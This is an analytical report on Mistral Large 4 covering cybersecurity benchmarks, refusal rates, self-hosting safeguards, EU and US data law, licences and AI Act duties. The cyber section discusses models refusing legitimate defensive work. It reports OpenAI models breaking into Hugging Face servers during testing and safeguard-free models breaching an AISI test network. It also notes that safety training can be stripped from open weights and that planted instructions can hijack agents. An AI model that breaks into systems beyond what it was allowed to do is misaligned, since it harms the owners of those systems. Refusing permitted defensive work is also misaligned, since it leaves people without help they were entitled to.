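- CyberGym-E2E-AA has 131 tasks in which the model finds a memory error, reproduces it to prove that it is real, and repairs it.

None of the tests requires a working attack. On the third test, the preview of Large 4 scored 82%, or about 107 of the 131 tasks, which Mistral called the highest score of any model. Mistral also reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refuse to do the task.

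Because a refusal scores zero, a model's result depends on how often it tries as well as how good it is:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

Refusals can make a more capable model score lower than a weaker one. A model that could solve 90% of the tasks but refuses 98% of them would score 1.8%, while a model that could solve only 60% and never refuses would score 60%. Maier made the same point in November, calling Large 4's 82% partly a measure of refusal policy. Artificial Analysis charts successes and safety blocks separately, so readers can see whether limited ability or safety blocks held a model back.

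The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. A model that can do this almost certainly has the skill to reproduce a known type of flaw and repair it. AISI notes that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public versions. A security team with an ordinary account would therefore be refused this kind of help.

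Large 4 does well on the whole index but is not the best open-weight model. It ranks third in the chart in Mistral's 29 October post, although Mistral's summary of the post describes it as the leading open-weight model in defensive security, and Pierre Stock told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular". The table also includes results from BB Arena, a benchmark in which the model must attack from outside, without the source code.

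| Model | Cyber Index, from Mistral's chart of 29 October 2026 | BB Arena labs solved, 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 21 of 100 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 12 of 100 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 3 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 8 of 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 12 of 100 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 8 of 100 |

Much of Large 4's index score comes from the reproduce-and-repair test. If the three tests count equally and the finished model kept the preview's 82%, that test supplies 27 of its 51 points, and the model averages only about 35% on the other two. Some of the 82% may reflect contamination, meaning the model saw the tasks in training, because they come from an academic dataset, while the other two tests use private tasks. A model that refused every reproduce-and-repair task could score at most 67% on such an index, regardless of skill.

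BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 private practice websites and interfaces with real types of flaw. A model solves a target only if it proves all four steps of the attack. Mistral Large 4 ranked 19th of 20 configurations, although it refused nothing. It completed 80 of the 400 steps, so it often started an attack but rarely finished one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved seven times as many targets for a third of the total cost, or $1.59 per solved target against $34.60 for Large 4. Claude Opus 5 came first with 22 solved, also without a refusal. The ranking leaves out 11 configurations because refusals stopped each of them on more than ten targets. BB Arena also sells similar practice targets to AI developers, but that gives it no obvious reason to mark Mistral down.

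Large 4 is therefore better at reading and repairing code than at attacking a live system. That suits a software company that wants to fix its own products, but a team that tests its defences by attacking them would do better with DeepSeek's model. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concluded in October that the independent tests support Mistral's cyber claims, and reported that the French security firm Orange Cyberdefense planned to test the model in depth. Mistral also quotes the US consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 detected flaws about as well as other leading models on its internal benchmark. Mistral chose this testimonial to promote its model, but the result is consistent with the Cyber Index on the type of work the model does well.

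### Defenders and attackers

Defenders have reason to want a model that does not refuse, because they often have to reproduce a flaw to convince a colleague it is real, and the first steps look much like an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai. Mistral argues that losing access to a capability during an incident can itself be a security risk.

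The case supports keeping an open-weight model ready for emergencies, but it is weaker evidence for Mistral in particular because the model that did the job was Chinese. A team that keeps Chinese weights out of its systems, or that mainly needs to repair code, would have a reason to choose Large 4. It should first try the model on its own incident exercises, because Large 4 is also trained to refuse malicious requests and may mistake some legitimate work for an attack.

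Others see a hazard in the same feature, because a model cannot check who is asking, and one that helps people who present themselves as defenders will also help some attackers. Mistral took this risk into account during the preview, when it gave a version with less moderation and more cyber ability only to vetted partners and state authorities. According to Maier, that version is not part of the open release. Maier also says that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in its live traffic and is adjusting its safeguards. It can change these on its own servers, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

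Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can remove its safety training, whether the model is French, American or Chinese. Developers can't easily prevent this, because the main purpose of releasing the weights is to let people change the model. The 97% refusal rate therefore applies only to Large 4 with its safeguards intact. Judging by BB Arena's results, removing them would not make Large 4 an exceptional attacker, since DeepSeek's freely available model is much stronger at that work. The extra danger from releasing Large 4 was probably small in late 2026, though it could be larger for a more capable successor.

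### What a self-hosting user has to provide

When a company uses a model through an API, the API's operator can filter requests and answers, keep logs, close the accounts of abusive users and respond to new attacks. A downloaded copy comes with only the safeguards trained into it. Further training by the user can accidentally weaken those safeguards, even when the training examples are harmless.

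A self-hosting user therefore needs to filter requests and answers if the public or a large staff will use the system. Mistral offers a moderation model for this, with 3 billion weights and a licence that allows free commercial use. The user writes the rules in ordinary language, and the model checks text and images against them. It runs on one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, which adds little to the eight large GPUs that Large 4 needs. A hospital and a security firm can set different rules, which is an advantage over a hosted service with one policy for everyone.

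A filter helps less against hijacking, because a planted instruction can look harmless. Limiting the damage is more reliable. An agent should have access only to the files and accounts its job requires, and a person should approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The user also needs named accounts and logs to trace misuse, and someone responsible for following news of attacks and updating the system. The user should repeat its safety tests after any further training or change of model.

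Companies that use a closed model through an API need most of these controls too, because a developer's filters do not check which files an employee may open. But a self-hosting user has no one else to notice a problem. The extra work may be modest for a bank with its own security team, while a small municipality would probably be safer with a hosted service, even if the operator occasionally refuses a legitimate request.

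## Laws and contracts on data access and control

US authorities can still reach data stored in Europe, because US law applies to the company that controls the data, wherever its servers are. A European supplier reduces this risk but may not remove it, particularly if the supplier also does business in the US or uses American subcontractors. Self-hosting an open-weight model removes most of the legal exposure, whether the weights are French or Chinese. Mistral's newest flagship is licensed more restrictively than several Chinese models.

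### US orders for data held in Europe

Arguments for sovereignty often start with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law on how investigators obtain data from technology companies. Its core provision, section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires providers to hand over customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the US. It covers companies that offer communication services or "remote computing", which means storing or processing data for the public. A company that sells access to an AI model very probably qualifies. The Swiss legal site datenrecht traces the law to a dispute in which Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland.

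In March 2025 the German Interior Ministry commissioned a legal opinion from the University of Cologne on US powers to obtain data. It became public in December 2025 through a freedom of information request. The Cologne scholars concluded that US courts interpret control broadly and treat a company as controlling data if one of its executives can arrange for it to be sent. A US parent company therefore normally controls what its German subsidiary stores. If the parent refuses to comply with an order for that data, a court can fine it.

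US investigators need a warrant to get the content of communications from a provider, according to the law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*. A judge has to find probable cause, so the CLOUD Act does not let officials browse a company's files at will. However, the FBI can demand some subscriber and billing records without asking a judge first.

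European customers have little protection if a judge approves an order. A provider has a statutory right to contest an order that would breach foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a data-access agreement with the US. According to datenrecht, only the UK and Australia have one, and the EU is still negotiating. For customers elsewhere in Europe, a provider can ask the court to weigh the conflict between the two countries' laws, but the judge has discretion over the decision.

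Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened. The risk is probably small for most businesses, but a US supplier cannot rule it out.

Cloud storage customers can encrypt their files and keep the key. The Cologne scholars thought that a provider without the key probably has nothing it must disclose, although US courts might punish a provider that deliberately locked itself out. Encryption works less well for AI because a model has to process readable text. Some chips can hide the text from the operator during processing, but the customer then has to trust the chip's design. A contract that requires the operator to delete requests immediately also helps, because the operator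 can't hand over text it no longer has.

### Intelligence surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies compel service providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the US. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) puts the number of people affected each year in the hundreds of thousands. The agencies do not need a warrant for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence approve categories of information for up to a year, and a court that meets in secret reviews these general rules.

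Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. Existing court approvals remain valid until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day. The renewal dispute is mainly about whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected material for information about Americans, so reform might do little for Europeans.

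It is also hard to tell which companies Section 702 covers. In 2022 a data centre operator convinced the surveillance court that it was not a covered provider. In 2024 Congress extended the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The Cologne scholars wrote that the new wording could include hairdressers and dental practices, according to datenrecht. The government has since promised to interpret the wording more narrowly, but the exact limits are classified.

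A separate presidential order, Executive Order 12333, also lets US agencies collect data abroad without any company's help, for instance by exploiting security flaws. No choice of supplier removes this risk, and a badly maintained server in a town hall may be easier to break into than a large American cloud.

### The GDPR and transfers to the US

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts sending personal data, such as a customer's name in an email, to countries outside the EU and its close partners. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's (Bird & Bird, *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*). Without one, companies need other safeguards, usually standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved.

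The current decision for the US, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers only companies that sign up to it. More than 3,700 had done so by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down two earlier arrangements because of US surveillance and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans.

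The framework is valid, but it faces two threats. The first is an appeal to the Court of Justice by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He filed it in October 2025, a month after the EU's General Court rejected his case. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he argues that the Data Protection Review Court, the US body that hears Europeans' complaints, is not an independent tribunal established by law. He also argues that US agencies should need approval before they collect data in bulk. The General Court had accepted judicial review after collection. The Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

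The other threat is a US Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The Commission's decision on the framework refers to the FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) by the campaign group noyb. Its founder, Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended both earlier arrangements and was drafting another case in August. The EU's data protection authorities have also asked the Commission to review the framework.

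Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible, replied that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Her answer is fair about the FTC, but noyb also criticizes the Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the US Justice Department and rests on a presidential order that the president can change. Surveillance and weak remedies brought down both earlier arrangements, so Latombe's appeal may be the more serious threat.

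If the Court of Justice strikes down the framework, companies could use the standard clauses instead. They would have to assess whether US surveillance law makes those clauses ineffective, as the court required when it annulled the previous arrangement in 2020. Using US models would not immediately become illegal, but it would take more legal work and carry more risk.

Germany's data protection authorities decided in January 2023 that when a US company's data centre is in the EU, the mere possibility of access by the American parent does not amount to a transfer. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports a similar view from three lawyers, who think companies can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully, though other experts disagree. Using a US service can therefore comply with the GDPR even though a US order could reach the data.

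A European subsidiary that receives a US order for personal data may be unable to obey both US and EU law. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's decision is not by itself a sufficient basis for handing over personal data, as CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act* explains. The subsidiary risks a fine in Europe if it complies, and its parent risks one in the US if it doesn't.

### Chinese law and the DeepSeek app

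Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. Officials must follow approval procedures, but neither law requires an independent court to authorise a request. The US system is also secretive, but court rulings, company reports and debates in Congress provide a public record of it. China has no comparable record, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials use these powers on foreign users' data.

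The EU has no adequacy decision for China. DeepSeek's privacy policy in early 2025 stated that the company kept users' data on servers in China. Because DeepSeek had no office in the EU, each national data protection authority could act against it directly.

Italy acted first. On 28 January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which data its app collected, on what legal basis, and whether the data went to China. DeepSeek's companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, but the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. Such an order remains in force until the authority lifts it or a court overturns it.

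Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app or meet the EU's conditions for transferring data abroad. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. She said DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had protection equivalent to the EU's in China, where the authorities have extensive access to data and foreign users lack effective remedies. Apple and Google then had to examine the report and decide for themselves whether to remove the app.

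Both measures concern the service that DeepSeek runs, so they do not prevent a company in Milan or Munich from running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. The Garante has also acted against a US company, restricting OpenAI's ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data and the lack of age checks.

### Whether a European supplier is out of reach

A company without a US parent has an advantage because no American owner can order it to hand over data. US courts may still have power over it, depending on its own ties to the US. Greenberg Traurig (2024), a US law firm, set out two ways for a European company to stay outside the CLOUD Act. It can have no corporate ties to a company with a US presence and too few other contacts with the country to give US courts power over it, which includes not selling to US customers. Or it can have a US affiliate, as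 long as the affiliate has no possession, custody or control of the data in the EU. The firm also advised against giving US nationals access to the data.

Mistral cannot rely on the first way. It has an office in California and, since August 2026, has let customers choose to have requests processed in the US, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Its protection depends on whether its American staff and affiliates can obtain European customers' data. A buyer can ask Mistral for a written answer.

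The Cologne scholars also warned that selling to US customers can be enough to bring a foreign cloud company before a US court. Datenrecht cites a trademark case that a US court accepted against Scrutinizer, a German software firm, because it had served around 150 American customers over several years, with revenue of about $200,000. That dispute was about Scrutinizer's American business. This type of jurisdiction covers only cases that arise from a company's US activity, so an order for a German customer's data would be harder to justify on the same basis. A US branch of the European company would be a stronger basis than a few American customers.

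Server location also matters for intelligence surveillance. The Cologne scholars found that Section 702 covers data on US soil whatever the company's nationality, so a European customer who chose Mistral's American servers would give up much of the benefit of a French supplier. They were less sure whether a European parent company must hand over data because it has a US subsidiary. An earlier opinion for Germany's data protection authorities, as summarized on JD Supra, reached a similar conclusion and added that Section 702 may not apply at all to data that only non-Americans hold outside the US.

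European ownership is therefore a good reason to expect less exposure, but not proof that there is none, and the same is true of European control over American technology. *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin, 2026) describes a Commission framework that rates cloud suppliers on 48 criteria, including legal control. In April 2026 a Belgian-led group won one of four Commission contracts by offering services from S3NS, a French company that runs Google's cloud technology and belongs to the defence group Thales. The three winners that used European technology received a higher sovereignty rating.

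### Mistral's terms for customers' data

Mistral's 2025 terms allowed it to train its models on conversations from the free and individual paid versions of its chatbot unless the user opted out. By default, it did not train on conversations from team and enterprise plans. OpenAI had a similar arrangement for ChatGPT, so individuals who chose Mistral's chatbot for privacy still had to opt out. Terms change often, so users of the chatbot, now called Vibe, should check their current settings before entering anything confidential. France's data protection authority, CNIL, supervises Mistral and handles complaints about it.

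A business that uses the API needs a data-processing agreement. Under the GDPR, this contract allows the supplier to use personal data only on the customer's instructions and sets rules for its subcontractors, called sub-processors. Mistral publishes a list of its sub-processors, which in 2025 included Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. The company has since opened its own data centres, so the list may have changed.

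Mistral promises to process requests in the region the customer selects, except for "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors" elsewhere. The exception may cover nothing more sensitive than billing data. Before sending confidential text, a customer should ask which sub-processors can see the content of requests, where they are and who owns them. A customer who uses Mistral's models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud is as exposed to US orders as with an American model, because the operator is American.

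### Licences

A licence determines what people may do with weights they have downloaded. Mistral released many of its models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notices and mark their changes. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* lists Small 4 under this licence. Some older models had stricter terms. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists the coding model Codestral under a "non-production" licence and Pixtral Large under a research licence, so a business needed a separate agreement to use them commercially.

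Large 4 falls between these two types. Companies may modify it and use it commercially, but according to Maier, a business must agree a further licence with Mistral before selling access to it. He considers this a reasonable business choice, but it means that Large 4 is not strictly open source.

Chinese models have often had more permissive licences than Mistral's. The table compares Chinese flagship releases from 2025, when the leading Chinese developers settled on their usual terms, with Mistral's.

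| Model | Licence | Can another company sell access to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Mistral Small 4 (March 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Mistral's own, based on the MIT licence | Only with a separate licence from Mistral |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | MIT | Yes |
| Qwen 3 from Alibaba (April 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
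| Kimi K2 from Moonshot (July 2025) | Modified MIT | Yes, but very large services must display the model's name |
| GLM-4.5 from Z.ai (July 2025) | MIT | Yes |

The MIT licence is shorter than Apache 2.0 and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Moonshot's extra condition applies only to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, so it affects almost no European companies. A developer can change its terms with each release, as Mistral did between Large 3 and Large 4, so a buyer should read the licence for the exact version.

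Only hosts that have an agreement with Mistral can offer Large 4, so customers who rent it may have few other hosts to move to, even if they never plan to sell AI services. A shared IT company that runs Large 4 for several municipalities should ask Mistral whether that counts as offering the model as a service.

### Example: a hospital that summarises patient letters

Suppose a German hospital wants a model to summarize doctors' letters to each other about patients. The GDPR gives health data special protection. German criminal law punishes doctors and their staff for revealing patients' secrets, but lets them use outside service providers whose help they need if those providers accept a duty of secrecy. Since 2024, section 393 of Germany's Social Code, Book V, has restricted cloud processing of health data to the EU, countries with equivalent status and countries with an adequacy decision.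 The cloud service also needs a C5 security attestation. Some German states have additional rules for hospitals.

The table applies these laws to the routes from the background section. Collection under Executive Order 12333 remains possible on all of them.

| Route | Legal exposure it removes | Legal exposure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| US model from a US company, processed in the US | Chinese law | CLOUD Act, Section 702, and loss of the legal basis if the EU-US framework falls |
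| US model from an EU data centre | Most dependence on the EU-US framework | CLOUD Act and Section 702 through the US parent |
| Chinese company's own app or API | Most exposure to US orders | Chinese law on cooperation with the state, and no lawful basis under section 393 |
| Chinese open weights on European servers | Chinese state access to the letters through the developer | US orders, if the host has US ties |
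| Mistral's API with European processing | Control by a US parent | Mistral's own US ties and any foreign sub-processors |
| Mistral weights, self-hosted | Access through the model's supplier, and transfers abroad | Licence terms if the hospital serves others |
| Fully open European research model, self-hosted | Access through the model's supplier, and transfers abroad | Few beyond the hospital's own duties |

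A hospital cannot use the Chinese app or API, because the EU has no adequacy decision for China. It can lawfully process data in the US only while the EU-US framework stands, and only with companies that have joined it. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, standard contract clauses would not make US processing lawful, because section 393 requires an adequacy decision. A hospital that wants a US model would therefore be better off using one hosted in an EU data centre, though it would still face some risk of US orders to hand over data.

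Using Mistral's API avoids an American parent company, but the hospital still has to check that the service has a C5 attestation and that no sub-processor handles letters in a country that section 393 excludes. If either check fails, using Mistral is no more lawful for this purpose than using an American supplier.

Self-hosting gives the hospital the strongest legal position, and where the weights come from makes little difference to that position. GLM-5.3 on the hospital's own servers would send nothing to China as long as the hospital blocked outgoing connections. The weights could still contain hidden faults, but that is a security risk rather than a data-law one. Mistral says that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud environments, which suggests that many organisations find self-hosting practical.

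Self-hosting does not protect letters stored elsewhere. If the hospital keeps its email and documents in an American cloud service, US authorities can seek the letters there, so moving only the summaries in-house would gain little. The hospital also remains responsible for access rights, deletion and, where the risk is high, a data protection impact assessment.

Summarising letters is a fairly narrow task, so the hospital could try a small model such as Small 4 on a single server before considering Large 4. Under any jurisdiction, doctors would need to check the summaries against the original letters, since a missing allergy could harm a patient. A small hospital without technical staff would probably do better with a German or other EU host that has a C5 attestation and no US parent. It could also remove names and dates of birth before sending the letters, though a rare diagnosis may still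 identify a patient.

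## Disclosures, EU rules and independent ratings

The EU's AI Act covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so a French model and a Chinese one face the same rules. Mistral signed all of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign. Mistral discloses about as little about its training data as those US companies, and far less than the Apertus project. Two well-known 2025 ratings of safety practices do not include Mistral.

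### What developers must do

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 53, its developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027.

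Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model does not deserve the label. If the label stands, the developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

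Developers of open-weight models can skip the documentation for regulators and business customers if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, and they lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk. Commission guidelines from July 2025 also exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Large 4's licence appears to fall under this exclusion because it limits selling access. Mistral would therefore have to provide full documentation for Large 4 even below the systemic-risk threshold, while a Chinese developer could avoid it for a smaller model under the MIT licence.

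A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, which no hospital or insurer is likely to approach. The duties can still fall on a European company that builds products on Chinese weights. If the developer has expressly excluded the EU, as Tencent did in the licences of some Hunyuan models, the European company that brings the model to the EU market counts as its provider.

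### The Code of Practice and its enforcement

Companies can use the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

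The Code's signatories include Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused the whole Code because it considered it too restrictive, TechInformed reported. No Chinese company is on the Commission's list. Companies can legally decline to sign, and DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax have published training summaries without signing.

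The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to test models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, had only 36 staff in its evaluation unit at the end of July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

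The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not immediately say whether they were among the companies contacted. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

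In practice, the Commission has more leverage over some developers than others. It could bar DeepSeek's API from the EU market, but not the weights that European companies already run, and it might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office. Mistral has its headquarters and much of its business in the EU, so it has the most to lose by ignoring a request.

### Whether Large 4 passes the threshold

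Mistral gave Franzen the number of chips and the length of the training run, which is enough for a rough estimate:

training operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

Mistral used 4,000 chips for about two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Nvidia specifies a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip at 16-bit precision. Training runs reach only part of this peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

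The figures in DeepSeek's technical report on V3 give a realistic estimate of that share. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. V3 has 37 billion active weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours, so each chip averaged 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, a third of its peak. If Mistral's chips also ran at a third of their peak, training Large 4 took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

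| Scenario | Chips | Days | Share of peak | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's efficiency | 4,000 | 60 | 33% | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Slightly fewer chips, shorter run | 3,800 | 50 | 33% | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| The same, with poor efficiency | 3,800 | 50 | 20% | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Better efficiency | 4,000 | 60 | 45% | 2.3 × 10^25 |

Large 4 therefore probably passes the threshold, but not by much. With 4,000 chips and 60 days, it would fall short only if the chips averaged less than about 19% of their peak. One reason for doubt is that, with 49 billion active weights, the central estimate implies about 58 trillion tokens of training text. That is nearly six times what OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude, and Mistral has not said it used that much. About 34 trillion would be enough to reach the threshold. The Act also counts computing for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data,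 so the weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview add to the total.

The same method suggests that Large 3 probably stayed below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would have needed nearly four months at DeepSeek's efficiency to reach that total. Mistral's legal site lists the model as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. The site classifies each model family, so it is the first place to check how Mistral treats Large 4.

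If Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral has to manage risks in a model that anyone can copy and change. Protecting the weights from theft means little once they are public, so Mistral's assessment before release matters most. It used the preview to let developers, security specialists and government authorities try the model first.

### What Mistral reveals about its data

Mistral says on a help page that it does not disclose its training datasets because keeping them private protects its intellectual property and the quality of its models.

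The AI Act has forced Mistral to be a little more open. In December 2025 the advocacy group Open Future complained that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series had all been released without a meaningful public summary of their training data (*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, 2025). In spring 2026 the European Open Source AI Index still found nothing about the data behind Large 3. Mistral has now published summaries for Large 3, Small 4 and the three small Ministral models.

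Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Ministral 3 8B names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Mistral describes the sites its own crawlers visited as general-knowledge websites, specialised academic and technical sources, and government or legal domains. In its template, the Commission asks large developers to name the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Mistral entered "NA" in the field for the crawler's name.

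A newspaper cannot tell from these categories whether Mistral copied its site. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law lets companies mine works that are lawfully accessible online unless the owner has opted out, and the summary should help owners judge whether a developer followed those conditions.

The summary does disclose that the model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens, user data where people had not opted out, text that Mistral's own Small 3.1 and Medium 3 generated, and synthetic data from outside suppliers. Mistral dated the document 31 July 2025, four months before it released the model. The year is presumably a mistake for 2026, since the summary for the 3B model is dated 31 July 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026).

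The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method. The transparency grade reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct a summary is, and the usefulness grade reflects how easily readers can find and understand the information. The table gives some grades from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* in early December 2026.

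| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public research project | A | A+ |
| Kolibri | Aleph Alpha, Germany | A+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia, US | B | C+ |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax, China | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, US | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, US | C | D+ |
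| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, China | D+ | D+ |

European developers hold most of the top places, but Mistral ranks in the middle with the US companies. Aleph Alpha also sells models to businesses, yet it got the highest grade for transparency. Trade secrecy therefore does not fully explain Mistral's vagueness, although Aleph Alpha may have less to lose from disclosure because it is not competing to have the top-ranked model.

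The lab also listed 46 models for which it could not find a summary, though they need one according to its preliminary analysis. They include two Mistral coding models, Devstral Small and Devstral 2, along with 14 models from Google and six from Anthropic. None of the lab's lists included Large 4, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or any Qwen model, so the grades do not help a buyer choose between Large 4 and its main Chinese rivals.

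### "Clear lineage" and copyright

When Mistral released Large 4's weights, it described the model as trained from scratch in Europe "with clear lineage from inception to release". If "lineage" means where the model was trained and by whom, the claim is specific, and Mistral has supported it by disclosing the number of chips, the training time and the location. A buyer worried about hidden changes to a model's weights can reasonably give this claim some value.

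If lineage includes the training data, outsiders cannot check the claim of clear lineage, because Mistral withholds its datasets. The Ministral summary shows that an earlier model was trained partly on synthetic data from unnamed suppliers, some of which could have come from American or Chinese models. Apertus is fully open, so its lineage is clear in this fuller sense.

The missing information matters most in copyright disputes. In February 2026 investigators accused Mistral of training Large 3 on thousands of copyrighted books, songs and articles without permission and of ignoring opt-out requests. They said the model reproduced large portions of protected works. The OECD's *Mistral AI Accused of Massive Copyright Infringement in Model Training* (2026) reports the accusation, but it is an AI-generated summary of press reports, not proof, and such an entry does not require a court ruling.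 Mistral says in the Ministral summary that its crawlers obey robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may copy from a website. Both could be true, because an archive such as Common Crawl can contain copies that other people made and posted without permission.

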